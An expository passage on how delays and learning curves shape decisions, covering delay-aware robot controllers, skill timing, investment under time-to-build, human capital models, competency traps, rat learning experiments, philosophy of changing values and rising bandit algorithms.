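Adding the queue to the state helps only if the agent is right about which actions will take effect and when. Wen and colleagues examined what happens when two well-known controllers, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, are wrong about this. Both rely on a world model, a learned model of how the surroundings respond to actions. TD-MPC2 uses its world model to simulate candidate sequences of actions, then carries out the first action of the best one. DreamerV3 keeps a running summary of the situation, which it updates at each step from the previous action and the new observation.

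In their first test, Wen and colleagues replayed the same planned commands in TD-MPC2's environment from the same starting states and changed only how late the commands arrived. Returns fell as the delay grew. They then told the planner which action was currently in effect, or which actions were waiting, but this was not enough. Performance improved when the planner received the exact sequence of actions that would take effect in the future and used it to predict future states. A list of pending actions shows what will happen to the commands the agent has already sent, but not whether later commands in its plan will arrive late or get lost, as they may when delays are random.

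A real controller cannot know in advance which messages the network will lose. Wen and colleagues therefore have TD-MPC2 send its whole plan at each step. The machinery carrying out the actions stores it and follows it until a newer plan arrives. They tested this on three simulated walking and hopping tasks with random delays, bursts of delay, lost messages and messages out of order. The usual method of sending one action at a time got on average 28% of the return it got without these disturbances, while sending the whole plan got 73%. A simpler buffer that also replaced old plans with new ones reached 72%, so nearly all the improvement came from having a stored plan to fall back on.

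Late commands cause a different problem for DreamerV3, which may attribute the robot's movement to the command it issued when another action caused it. Wen and colleagues corrected this by sending back a receipt with each observation to identify the action in effect. Compared with the usual feedback, this raised the return by 13% to 19% of the undisturbed return under random delay, lost messages and out-of-order messages, but made little difference under fixed delays. The receipts helped models trained on applied actions, but did not reliably help models trained on issued commands.

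Combining a correction with training on delays could do harm. Wen and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 controllers on the simulated walker under different conditions, and measured their average returns over six kinds of disturbance:

| Delays during training | Return when sending one action | Return when sending the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 327 | 603 |
| Always two steps | 256 | 52 |
| Random, up to three steps | 442 | 445 |

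Wen and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that a controller trained with delays has already learned to allow for them, so the correction makes it compensate twice. Even the controllers trained without delays did worse with the whole plan when every command was exactly three steps late, scoring 84 compared with 194. So a good method of handling delay can make an agent perform worse if it doesn't fit the delay or what the agent has already learned.

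### Choosing a skill for the moment when it will start

An agent that chooses between skills needs to know how likely each one is to succeed when it starts, which may be some time after the choice. Omidi, Leva and Vaughan (2026), in *Time-Indexed Skill Success Models for Latency-Aware Skill Selection and Timing*, studied a simulated robot arm that has to catch a sliding puck before it leaves the table and then put it in a bin. The arm has three skills. It can grasp the puck in motion, block its path, or wait for it to slow down and pick it up. The table shows how often each skill completed the task when it started at once and when it started a fifth of a second later:

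| Skill | Success when started at once | Success when started 0.2 seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the moving puck | 44.5% | 35.9% |
| Block its path | 43.7% | 36.7% |
| Wait for it to slow down | 36.8% | 36.9% |

The delay removes the advantage of the two faster skills. For slow pucks, grasping in motion is best if the arm starts at once, but waiting is best if the arm starts 0.2 seconds later.

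Omidi and colleagues use G(z, τ) for the probability that the whole task succeeds if a skill starts τ seconds after the robot observes state z. If the robot keeps still until then, and z contains everything relevant to the future, then

G(z, τ) = E[ G(z_τ, 0) | z ]

where z_τ is the state when the skill starts. The chance of success after a delay is therefore the average chance of immediate success over the states that may have come about by then. Success at the expected state can be a poor substitute. Suppose a hand catches a ball if it is within 16 millimetres of it, and the ball is equally likely to arrive 20 millimetres to the left or the right of the hand. Its expected position is exactly at the hand, but the catch is certain to fail.

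To learn G directly, Omidi and colleagues ran 20,000 training episodes, saved the simulation at up to nine moments in each, and started every skill from every saved moment. On 2,000 new episodes with a delay of 200 milliseconds, a planner that used the resulting model completed the task 52.8% of the time, compared with 47.5% for a planner whose model assumed an immediate start. The first planner could also wait longer than the delay required, and did so in about a third of episodes. When Omidi and colleagues paused the simulated world while the planners were computing, success rates at a delay of 300 milliseconds were 17 to 23 percentage points too high, and most of the differences between planners disappeared. Tests in which the world waits for the agent can therefore misrepresent how it will perform.

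They then tested the predictions on a real arm that had to catch a golf ball rolling down a slope, and delayed most of its starts by 0.2 seconds. The model without delay gave 35 of the delayed attempts at least an 80% chance of success, with an average of 99%. The arm caught the ball in 22 of them, or 63%. The model that allowed for the delay predicted 56%. The arm caught the ball on all ten attempts without an added delay, consistent with the high success rate predicted by the model without delay.

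This is good evidence that an accurate estimate of a skill can become badly wrong after a fifth of a second. It is weaker evidence for learning a special model of delays. Omidi and colleagues also tried predicting the ball's motion from physics and applying the simpler model to the predicted states, which gave an average of 60% and was slightly more accurate overall. The ball's path was predictable, and the hand could be off by about 16 millimetres and still catch it. The hardware test covered only one skill and one delay, on a single day, and the comparison between planners was only in simulation.

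### When a delay is a reason to start early

Economists have studied a much longer delay, between paying for a project and earning anything from it. They usually conclude that uncertainty favours waiting to invest. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) shows that the rule "invest if benefits exceed costs" leaves out the value of being able to invest later instead. *Invest or Exit?* (2019) gives three standard conditions under which more uncertainty makes it best to wait longer: the investment is irreversible, the uncertainty resolves gradually, and the firm is free to postpone.

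In 1996 the economists Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange published a model in which a lag before the project pays off can reverse this effect. A small example shows how. A firm can build a plant for 14. If the plant were ready at once, it would earn 6 this year. In a calm market it would also earn 6 in each of the next two years, after which the market ends. In a volatile market it would earn either 16 in both of those years or −4 in both, with equal probability. The firm finds out which at the start of next year, and can leave the plant idle at no cost. Ignoring discounting, its choices are worth:

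| Market | Time to build | Build now | Wait a year, then build only if it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | None | 4 | 0 |
| Volatile | None | 8 | 9 |
| Calm | One year | −2 | 0 |
| Volatile | One year | 2 | 1 |

When building takes no time, volatility makes it better to wait. The firm gives up this year's 6, but it can still earn 16 in both good years, and it avoids paying for a plant it would leave idle in a bad market. But if building takes a year, volatility makes it better to start now, because a firm that waits for good news misses the first good year while it builds. That year is worth more in a more volatile market, and a firm that starts now loses no more in the bad case, because it can leave the plant idle. A musician who waits for an invitation before learning a concerto may be in the same position, if the invitation leaves her too little time to learn it.

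The reversal depends on the details of the model. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) modifies the 1996 model so that it has an exact solution. With a short lag, uncertainty reduces investment. With a long enough lag, investment first rises as uncertainty increases and then falls, and the range over which it rises is wider when the lag is longer. In *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, the best timing and scale of investment are the same as under certainty if the lag exceeds a certain threshold and the firm does not discount the future. In the model of *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty* (2014), uncertainty always delays investment, however long the project takes to build. So a long lag alone is not a reason to start early under uncertainty. In the example, the firm must also be able to get out cheaply if things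 go badly.

### Is a decision like a queued command?

All these methods need some model of the delay, whether it is a fixed number of steps, a set of probabilities or a large number of trials. Omidi and colleagues could return their simulation to the same moment and start each skill after every possible delay. A pianist can't repeat the same spring, so she has to estimate the effects of delay from other people's experience or from her own experience with earlier pieces.

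Enlarging the state also means assuming that pending actions take effect unless something outside the agent prevents them. This is reasonable for a turn of the tap, but less clearly so for a decision in January to practise in March, because the pianist can still change her mind. Wen and colleagues' buffer is closer to her situation, since a new plan replaces whatever remains of the old one. But their controller scores both plans by the same rewards, so a tiring evening would not by itself lead it to abandon a plan.

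A modeller could represent the pianist's January decision in the state in at least three ways. If it is a pending action that is certain to take effect, learning the hard piece is worth 50 and she should choose it over the easy piece, which is worth 40. If she will complete the pending action only with probability q, learning the hard piece is worth 30 + 20q, as it was on Hedden's view. The model could instead have no pending action and give her a new choice every evening, which she makes according to what she wants by then. A Markov decision process can represent any of the three, so the modeller must first decide how far the pianist's later choices are already settled.

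## Practice as an investment when the learning curve is known

A model's state can include the agent's skill, just as it can include commands that have not yet taken effect. Practice is then an action that gives up some reward now to move the agent to a state in which its attempts are more likely to succeed. To calculate the benefit, we need a learning curve, which relates the amount of practice to the resulting skill. We assume for now that the agent knows its learning curve.

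Let k be the agent's skill, x the amount it practises in the present period, and n the number of periods it has left. The value of having skill k is

V_n(k) = max over x of [ r(k, x) + γ V_{n−1}(k′) ]

The first term, r(k, x), is what the agent gains this period by using its skill, minus what it spends or gives up to practise, including anything it could have earned or enjoyed in the same hours. The learning curve gives k′, the agent's skill after starting at k and practising x. The second term is the value of having skill k′ with one period fewer left, discounted by γ because it comes a period later. When no periods are left, the value is 0. If the agent is unsure how much it will improve, it averages the second term over the skill levels it might reach. This is the equation for a Markov decision process with skill as part of the state.

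More practice usually lowers the first term and raises the second. Pollock had to evaluate whole plans to count the later benefits of practice. Here the second term accounts for those benefits.

Whether practice is worthwhile depends on how many periods are left. Suppose a café pianist plays one set a week, worth 10 to her if it goes well. A weekend of practice would lower her utility by 3 but permanently raise her chance of playing well by 0.1, which is worth 1 per set. Ignoring discounting, she should practise only if she has more than three sets left.

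### The shape of the curve

Early practice often brings the largest gains. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, cite studies of aircraft factories before and during the Second World War, which found that the labour cost of the nth airframe was roughly

C_n = C_1 × n^(−a)

where C_1 is the cost of the first one and a is a constant. If a is 0.32, each doubling of total output cuts the cost by a fifth. The factory gets the first such cut by building one more airframe, but after 100 airframes it has to build another 100. Estimates of the learning rate vary widely between industries and products.

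The shape of the curve also affects how many skills to practise. *Optimal Practice Allocation Under Learning Saturation* (2026) treats this as a problem of dividing a fixed amount of practice among skills, each with its own learning curve. Suppose a pianist has four months to divide between two pieces, and successive months on either piece raise her chance of playing it well by 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.02. Two months on each piece would raise each chance by 0.45, while four months on one would raise that chance by 0.52 and leave the other unchanged. If the gains came in the opposite order, two months on each would raise each chance by only 0.07, and she would do better to spend all four months on one piece. Both comparisons assume that the pieces are worth the same to her and that being able to play both has no extra value.

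### Why investment falls as the horizon shortens

The economist Yoram Ben-Porath gave the idea of skill as an investment its classic form. Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, describes a person who divides a fixed amount of working time between earning money and building up human capital, the stock of skills that determines how much she can earn. Her capital K earns a₀ per unit per year, so she could earn a₀K if she worked all the time. If she devotes a share s of her capital to learning, she gives up a₀sK in earnings, and she may also pay for lessons or books. Her stock changes at the rate

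K̇ = Q − δK

where Q is the new human capital she produces and δ is the rate at which existing skills deteriorate. Her aim is to maximise her total discounted earnings, after the cost of learning, up to a known date T.

A unit of skill that she acquires at time t earns money until T, but its contribution shrinks at the rate δ and she discounts later earnings at the interest rate r. Its value is therefore

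P_t = a₀ / (r + δ) × [1 − e^(−(r + δ)(T − t))]

Suppose a unit of skill earns 1 a year, the interest rate is 6%, and skills deteriorate by 4% a year. Then the value of acquiring one more unit is:

| Years left to use it | Value of one more unit |
|---|---|
| 40 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0 |

The value falls slowly at first because distant earnings count for little anyway, and then quickly as the end approaches.

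Each additional unit of skill she learns in a year also costs more than the last, so she spreads her learning over time. Each year she learns until the cost of one more unit equals its value, so she learns less as that value falls. If learning twice as much in a year costs four times as much, she will learn about 40% as much per year with five years left as with forty, and spend about 16% as much on it.

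The model divides a working life into phases. A young person has little capital and a long future, so she may study full time and earn nothing. Later she works and learns, and spends a shrinking share of her time learning until she stops at T. Her earnings rise partly because she is more skilled and partly because she spends less time learning. If skills deteriorate, her earnings therefore peak after her ability to earn has begun to decline.

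In Ben-Porath's model, being more skilled has two effects on how much a person invests in learning, and they cancel out once she is both working and learning. She learns faster, which favours investing more, but her working time is also worth more, so an hour of study costs her more in lost earnings. García and Heckman (2023), in *The Ben-Porath Model and Beyond*, call this a neutrality assumption and note that it simplifies the calculation. The assumption is less plausible for a pianist who practises in evenings she would otherwise spend resting, because improving at the piano doesn't make rest more valuable.

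Economists have used the model to explain why people get more education when they expect to live longer. Hazan (2007), in *Longevity and Lifetime Labor Input*, adds leisure to the model and derives a condition that total lifetime work must meet for longer life to increase investment in this way. The condition did not hold for American men born between 1840 and 1970, and the data suggest a similar pattern in Western Europe. This is evidence against longer life as an explanation for the growth of schooling. The reasoning about horizons still holds, but the relevant horizon is how much someone will use the skill, which can differ from how long she will live.

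### The value of a stopping point

The pianist choosing a recital piece has a horizon of one performance, in June. Practising for the hard piece is worth 50 to her, compared with 40 for the easy one.

Now suppose that her 0.7 chance of success after practice is an average. She may be a fast learner, who is certain to succeed after five months, or a slow one, whose chance would be only 0.4. The two are equally likely, and half-way through she will find out which she is. We can work backwards from there:

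| Half-way result | Value of practising to the end | Value of switching to the easy piece |
|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 1.0 × 100 − 20 = 80 | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| Slow learner | 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 | 40 − 10 = 30 |

She should continue if she is fast and switch if she is slow. In January, this plan is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55. Practising to the end in either case would be worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50, as before. The extra 5 comes from the 50% chance that she is slow and gains 10 by switching.

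The news is useful only because it can change what she does. If the two chances of success were 0.8 and 0.6, the average would still be 0.7. But even a slow learner would do better to continue, because continuing would be worth 40 and switching only 30. The plan would then be worth 50 whether or not she got the news.

The earlier she finds out how fast she will learn, the more her plan is worth. Assuming the costs build up evenly, it would be worth 60 if she found out before starting, 52.5 if she found out three-quarters of the way through, and 50 if she found out only in June, after finishing all the practice. A teacher who could tell her in January would therefore be worth up to 10 to her.

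The information also has to be reliable. Suppose the halfway result is only a sign of how fast she learns, and it is right 80% of the time, whichever kind of learner she is. After a bad sign, she still has a 0.2 chance of being fast, so continuing is worth 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20 = 32, which is more than the 30 she would get by stopping. She should therefore ignore the sign. If it were right 90% of the time, continuing after a bad sign would be worth 26, and she should stop. The whole plan would then be worth 52.

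The option to stop part-way can make it worth starting to learn a skill that would not be worth a firm commitment. If the easy piece were worth 52 to her instead of 40, it would be better than a firm commitment to the hard piece, which is worth 50. But if she could find out half-way whether she was fast or slow, and switch to the easy piece if she was slow, she would get 80 if fast and 42 if slow, an average of 61. So she should start practising the hard piece and review the decision in March.

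Earlier, the possibility of giving up half-way made the hard piece less attractive because she might give up when continuing was better by her January values. Here, she stops only when the evidence favours stopping.

### When an old skill stands in the way

Practice can also keep an agent using an inferior method. Suppose a self-taught pianist earns 10 a month playing with a poor technique. If she switched to a better one, she would earn 4 in the first month, 8 in the second, and 14 in every month after that. Over n months, where n is at least two, she would earn 10n with the old technique and 14n − 16 with the new one, so switching pays if she will play for more than four months. With three months left she should keep the old technique, but with two years left she would earn 80 more by switching.

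Levitt and March call the harmful version of this a competency trap. An organisation learns which of its procedures work best while also getting better at the ones it uses. Good results with an inferior procedure lead it to use that procedure more, so it gains too little experience with the superior one to make that one rewarding. A pianist falls into the same trap if she tries the new technique for a month, sees her earnings fall from 10 to 4 and goes back to the old one.

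According to Levitt and March, an organisation is unlikely to keep its old procedure if the new one has far more potential. Learning the new procedure quickly also reduces the risk of a trap, because its early results improve sooner. But an organisation that quickly settles on whichever procedure has done better so far is more likely to specialise in the wrong one. They cite the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine as familiar examples of procedures that may be far from the best. The survival of an inferior method doesn't prove there is a trap, though, since the burden of relearning might outweigh the benefit.

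Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996), in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, model the choice between staying with a technology and moving to a better one. A firm has to guess the best setting for its current technology, and each period's result helps it to guess better. Its expected output is

Gⁿ × (1 − v − σ²)

where n is the grade of the technology and G, which is greater than 1, is the improvement from one grade to the next. The firm's uncertainty about the best setting is v, which falls with experience, and σ² is random variation that experience cannot remove. Moving up a grade multiplies output by G but changes the firm's uncertainty from v to αv + e. The first part is the old uncertainty that carries over, and e is uncertainty peculiar to the new technology.

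Suppose G is 1.2, σ² is 0.4, α is 0.5 and e is 0.13. Two firms start at grade 0, one with much more experience than the other:

| Firm | Uncertainty | Output this period if it stays | Output this period if it switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Inexperienced | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

If both firms look only at current output, the experienced one stays and the inexperienced one switches. In the next period the inexperienced firm switches again and produces 0.57, slightly more than its rival. A third switch raises its output to about 0.70, while the experienced firm can never produce more than 0.60 with the old technology, however much it learns.

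The experienced firm's choice is right if it will close after this period, but otherwise it is probably short-sighted. If it switched in both this period and the next, it would lose 0.02 in the first and gain about 0.035 in the second. So even with only two periods left, switching is better if the firm values a unit of output in the next period at more than about 0.58 of a unit now.

Karp and Lee (2000), in *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology*, prove more generally that an inexperienced firm can still overtake an experienced one when both give some weight to the future, but never if both are patient enough. A patient firm will switch even when its current output will fall, because it counts the later benefits. Experience doesn't always discourage switching, either. If most knowledge of the old technology carries over and the new one adds little uncertainty, it can be best to master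 the present technology before moving to the next.

Someone who stays with an old method may be rational if she will not use the new one for long enough to make learning it worthwhile, or if she cares much less about later results. If she expects to use the new method for years and cares about her results in those years, she is short-sighted to judge it by its first results. Both conclusions depend on her knowing how quickly she would learn it, and she may have no good estimate if she has never tried it.

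### Rats that answer slowly while learning

A choice between reward now and faster learning can arise even in a decision that takes about a second. In *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making*, Masís, Chapman and colleagues (2023) trained 26 rats to tell two visual objects apart. A rat licked a central port to make one object appear on a screen, then licked a left or right port to answer, taking as long as it liked. A correct answer earned water, and a wrong one led to a timeout.

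An untrained rat can't tell the objects apart, so looking for longer does not help it to answer correctly. To get the most water per minute it should guess quickly. But a rat that answers quickly sees little of the object, so it learns less from each trial. In the model that Masís and colleagues derived, when accuracy is near 50%,

reward rate ≈ 0.5 / (D + W)

learning speed ∝ D / (D + W)

where D is the time the rat spends deciding and W is the rest of the time each trial takes. If W is 2 seconds, increasing D from half a second to 2 seconds lowers the reward rate from 0.2 to 0.125 per second, but makes learning two and a half times as fast.

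The rats started slowly and sped up as they became more accurate. At the start, one representative rat gave up more than 20% of the reward it could have earned, and the average over all 26 rats followed the same trend. After training, about 60% of the rats earned more than 99% of the maximum reward for their level of skill.

Masís and colleagues then used a model that gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and answers, and learns from its errors. A higher threshold means slower answers. They compared four ways of setting it:

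- The greedy policy always maximised the current reward rate.
- The constant policy never changed the threshold.
- The adaptive policy began with a high threshold and gradually moved it towards the greedy one.
- The globally optimal policy maximised total reward over the whole task, using information about the task's length and difficulty that a real animal would not have.

The greedy policy started well but learned slowly and earned the least in total. The constant and adaptive policies both earned 99% of what the globally optimal policy earned. At first, the rats were slower than the greedy policy but faster than the optimal one. The adaptive policy fitted the rats best overall, since their thresholds seemed to fall during training.

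This comparison could not show that slow answers caused faster learning, so Masís and colleagues controlled how fast 12 trained rats answered when given a new pair of objects. They randomly assigned seven to answer more slowly than their own previous average and five to answer more quickly. The slow group earned less at first but learned faster, and its reward rate overtook the fast group's about halfway through. Its total reward also tended to be higher by the end. Yawata, Makino and Ikegaya had already found, in *Answering hastily retards learning* (2018), that the faster responders among 22 rats took more sessions to learn, but faster and slower rats might have differed in other ways. Because Masís and colleagues assigned speeds at random, their result is much better evidence that speed itself matters.

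In a third experiment, 16 rats saw a new pair of visible objects, while eight saw objects too transparent for them to learn to distinguish. The first group slowed down for many sessions. The second slowed down only for the first half of the first session, and was soon answering faster than it had with familiar objects. If rats simply slowed down after mistakes, the second group would have stayed slow, because it was still wrong half the time.

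Masís and colleagues conclude that rats control their learning and invest in it when there is something to learn. The experiments support the claim that the rats' behaviour depends on whether they can learn, but don't show that a rat calculates the value of future skill. A habit of taking time over anything unfamiliar, and speeding up if no progress follows, would produce much the same behaviour, and the adaptive policy shows that such a habit need not lose much reward. The measure of the rats' skill also depends on the model being roughly right, and all the experiments used one kind of visual task.

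### How people choose what to practise

People have to decide what to practise as well as how long, and the evidence suggests that children learn to do this gradually. *Children Strategically Decide What to Practice* describes an experiment by Brinums and colleagues in which children aged four to seven could practise one of three games before a test. Only the six- and seven-year-olds tended to practise the game they would be tested on. In other studies, preschoolers and third graders did not spend more time on items they had previously got wrong, but children began to do so at about ten, as adults do. The developmental evidence is contradictory, however, about when children can plan their practice.

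Some evidence suggests that people take into account the future use of what they learn. Masís and colleagues cite a study in which learners who expected a test spent much more time on the harder items than learners who didn't, and another in which people were more willing to give up reward for information when they had longer to use it. The value equation implies that people should behave as they did in the second study.

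Practising an easier item is sometimes better than practising the hardest one. Suppose a student has one hour before a test and can use it either to raise her chance of answering a half-learned question from 0.5 to 0.9, or to raise her chance of answering an unfamiliar one from 0 to 0.2. If the two carry equal marks, she should study the half-learned question. To judge whether someone practises well, an experimenter therefore needs to know the learning curves as well as the test.

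### Skills that change what the agent values

Ben-Porath assumes that people value human capital only for what it earns them. This assumption is easy to relax if the skill simply brings other benefits. If the pianist would enjoy playing for friends after the recital, and this is worth 5 by her January values, practising the hard piece is worth 55 instead of 50.

It is harder to say what she should do if practice will change her values. Suppose that after five months she will hear faults she can't hear now, and will value a successful performance of the hard piece at only 60, while still valuing the easy piece at 40. By her January values, practising is worth 50, compared with 40 for the easy piece. By her later values, practising is worth only 0.7 × 60 − 20 = 22, so the easy piece is better. The value equation can add up rewards under either set of values, but it gives no basis for choosing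 between them.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a child, may be so unlike anything a person has known that she can't tell beforehand what they will be like for her, and so can't assign them a utility. They may also change her preferences, so that she would judge the choice differently afterwards. Learning a skill can raise both problems. Someone who has never played in an orchestra may not know what it is like, and years of training may make that experience central to her life.

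One reply to the first problem is to treat uncertainty about utilities like any other uncertainty. The pianist can ask people who have learned similar pieces how their tastes changed. If she concludes that success has a 0.75 chance of still being worth 100 and a 0.25 chance of being worth 60, its expected utility is 90. Practising is then worth 0.7 × 90 − 20 = 43, still slightly more than the easy piece. Paul objects that people who make major choices this way rely on facts about others where they would normally imagine their own futures. She suggests that one might instead choose an experience partly to discover what it is like and who one will become. The objection seems stronger for life-shaping choices than for a recital, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong in either case.

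Averaging does not solve the second problem, because the pianist might know exactly how her values will change and still not know which values to use. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should combine the utilities of her past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. If the pianist gives her January values a weight of w and her later values a weight of 1 − w, practising is worth 50w + 22(1 − w), which exceeds 40 only if w is above about 0.64. This proposal requires a common scale for the utilities of different selves, which is difficult to establish because the method of the three holidays fixes each person's scale only after someone has chosen a zero and a unit. The theory also needs an account of what determines the weights.

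In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who work to acquire values they do not yet fully have. She questions the idea that they do this by choosing between two known sets of values. A student may take a music appreciation class to come to love music, though she can't yet hear most of what there is to love in it. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a value she grasps only in part. The student knows that her present reason is incomplete and expects the class to give her a better one. On this view, it is a mistake to evaluate the class only by how much she enjoys music now, or to treat her later love of music as a change that merely happens to her.

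A defender of the investment model can accept much of this. If the change is gradual, the student can take one term of classes, see how her tastes are developing, and then decide whether to continue, just as the pianist can find out halfway through how fast she learns. But unlike a test of the pianist's learning speed, a term of music may already have changed the values by which the student decides whether to go on.

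## Learning systems that must discover what is worth practising

Ben-Porath's worker knows how much a year of study will add to her skill, but few real learners do. Someone who takes up the violin at forty can't say whether she will play passably in one year or in five. She has to practise to find out, which takes hours she could spend on something she already does well.

Computer scientists study this trade-off in the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". An agent repeatedly chooses among several actions whose rewards it doesn't know, and it learns about an action only by taking it. At each choice it can take the action that has done best so far or try another that may be better.

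### Why an agent gives up on a skill too early

In the standard version, which the statistician Herbert Robbins introduced in 1952, each action's payoffs vary at random around an average that never changes. An agent's regret is the total it would have earned by always using the best action, minus the total it did earn. *Adaptive Monte Carlo via Bandit Allocation* (2014) summarises a 1985 proof by Tze Leung Lai and Robbins that, for many such problems, the regret of any method that does reasonably well on all of them must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of choices made. Lai and Robbins also found a method that comes close to this limit. It gives each action an optimistic score, which is higher when the agent knows less about the action, and chooses the action with the highest score.

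A logarithm grows slowly, so a good method soon uses the actions that look worse only rarely. Suppose one action succeeds 40% of the time and another 10%. By Lai and Robbins's formula, a method that matches their limit will use the worse action only about 41 times in 10,000 choices. That is efficient if the success rates are fixed. But if the worse action is a skill that would overtake the other after 1,000 attempts, 41 attempts will hardly improve it, and the agent will keep treating it as a bad action.

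A smaller example shows how the mistake arises. Action A always gives a reward of 40. Action B gives 10 on its first use, and its reward rises by 10 with each further use until it reaches 100, where it stays.

| Number of uses | Total from A | Total from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 160 | 100 |
| 7 | 280 | 280 |
| 10 | 400 | 550 |
| 20 | 800 | 1,550 |

An agent with more than seven choices to make should use B every time. But if it tries each action once and then keeps to whichever paid more, it sees 40 and 10 and always chooses A, which is the simplest form of a competency trap. A longer trial of B may also fail, because B's latest payoff passes 40 only on its fifth use and its average only on its eighth. *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2025) uses a count of this kind to measure how hard a problem is. Once the agent has used the best action often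 enough for its average to stay ahead permanently, it can treat the payoffs as if they were fixed.

### Payoffs that rise with use

In 2016, Heidari and colleagues formulated the problem now called the rising bandit, in which an action's payoff can only rise or stay the same as the agent uses it. In the version that best fits practice, an action improves only when the agent uses it, so practising the piano does not improve the agent's violin playing.

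Regret needs a careful definition when actions improve with use. Ravichandran (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, retells an example from Heidari and colleagues in which one action always gives a reward of 0.1 and the other gives i/T on its ith use, where T is the total number of choices. If T is 100, always using the improving action earns 50.5, while always using the fixed action earns 10. Yet an agent that has only used the fixed action would get just 0.01 by switching for a single turn, so each of its choices looks right by itself. Researchers therefore measure regret in rising bandits by comparing the agent's total with what the best policy would have earned from the beginning, including the improvement that policy would have caused.

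The best policy is to use the same action every time. An action's payoffs never fall, so its average payoff over its first few uses can't be higher than its average over all T. An agent that switches between actions therefore earns no more per use from any of them than it would have averaged by using that action all T times. But the agent doesn't know which action is best.

Metelli, Trovò and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Rising Bandits*, designed an algorithm called R-ed-UCB for this problem. It relies on diminishing gains, meaning that each further use raises an action's payoff by no more than the use before it did. If the payoffs contain no random variation, the algorithm works like this:

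1. Use every action twice, to observe a payoff and a gain for each.
2. Estimate what each action would pay now if the agent had used it at every choice so far. The estimate is the latest payoff plus (t − n) times the latest gain, where t is the number of the present choice and n is how often the agent has used the action.
3. Use the action with the highest estimate, record what it pays, and return to step 2.

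When gains diminish, the estimate may be too high but is never too low. If it is too high, the agent uses the action more and finds that the action has stopped improving.

In the example, the agent begins by using A and B twice each. At the fifth choice, the estimate for A is 40 and the estimate for B is 20 + 3 × 10 = 50, so the agent uses B. B yields 30, the estimate for B rises to 60, and the agent never returns to A. Over any period of 12 or more choices, the agent's regret is 120, which is what it lost by trying A twice. If B had stopped improving at 30, the agent would have used it four times, seen no further gain and gone back to A, with a regret of 70.

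When payoffs vary at random, a single gain may be luck, so the algorithm estimates the gain by comparing the average of a recent batch of payoffs with that of the batch before. It then adds a margin for uncertainty. The batches grow in proportion to the number of uses.

Metelli and colleagues prove a limit on the algorithm's regret. For K actions with payoffs between 0 and 1 and no random variation,

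regret ≤ 2K + K × T^q × Σ g(l)^q

where g(l) is the largest gain that any action makes between its lth use and the next, and the sum runs over roughly the first T/K uses. The limit holds for every q from 0 to 1, so we can take whichever gives the lowest figure. Suppose there are two actions, and their gains are at most 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. Regret is then at most about 56 over 1,000 choices and about 110 over a million, so the average loss per choice becomes tiny. Random variation adds a term that grows roughly as T^(2/3), which is still slower than T.

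In a simulation with 15 actions, R-ed-UCB came second to a method that rates actions only by their recent payoffs. But R-ed-UCB did best on a two-action problem that Metelli and colleagues designed so that the better action could be identified only after long use. Some of the other methods adapted only after heavy losses, and the rest were still losing at a steady rate at the end. R-ed-UCB also did best at choosing which of seven learning programs to train on film reviews, although a program's gains in a single run need not diminish.

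### What no method can guarantee

Metelli and colleagues also show that without the assumption that gains diminish, every method has some problem on which its regret grows in proportion to T. An action that has produced no reward so far may soon produce a lot or may never produce any, and the agent can lose heavily by wrongly abandoning it or wrongly persisting with it.

Diminishing gains do not always keep the agent's regret low either. *Rising Rested Bandits* (Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò, 2024) proves that every method has regret of at least about T/64 on some two-action problem with diminishing gains. The guarantee for R-ed-UCB is consistent with this, because it is weak when actions keep improving for much of the available time.

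Ravichandran gives an example of how this happens. Suppose two actions both start at 0 and improve at the same steady rate. Over 100 uses, one reaches 1, for a total of about 50. The other stops improving at 0.5, for a total of about 37.5. The agent cannot tell which one it is using until it has used it 50 times. By then it is too late to switch from the worse action, because staying with it will earn another 25, while starting the better one will earn only 12.5.

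Researchers have therefore asked what share of the best possible total a method can guarantee. With k actions, a method that makes no random choices can guarantee only about 1/k of it. Choosing at random raises this to about 1/√k, apart from a logarithmic factor. Blum, Garicano and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, study a simple rule of this kind. The agent picks an action at random and keeps using it as long as its payoff after n uses is at least

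m × (n/τ)^α

and otherwise discards it for good and picks another. Here m is an estimate of the best action's final payoff, τ is close to the number of choices available, and α, which is above 0 and at most 1, sets how strict the rule is early on.

If m and τ are both 100, then after 25 uses an action must yield a reward of at least 25 when α is 1, and at least 50 when α is 0.5. The stricter rule, with α at 0.5, wastes less time on weak actions. If every action makes enough of its progress early, the guaranteed share with 100 actions improves from about 1/10 to about 1/4.6, ignoring constant factors. But if the best action improves by the same amount each time, the stricter rule discards it after a single use.

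Blum and colleagues suggest choosing α from the learning curves of similar past problems, and prove how many such problems are enough. A pianist does something similar when she asks a teacher how quickly earlier pupils learned a piece. So far, there is only modest evidence that fine-tuning α matters in practice. Ravichandran reports tests on the learning curves of 22 machine learning methods across 27 datasets. The best α varied, but on most datasets the choice made little difference compared with the statistical uncertainty.

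### How robots choose what to practise

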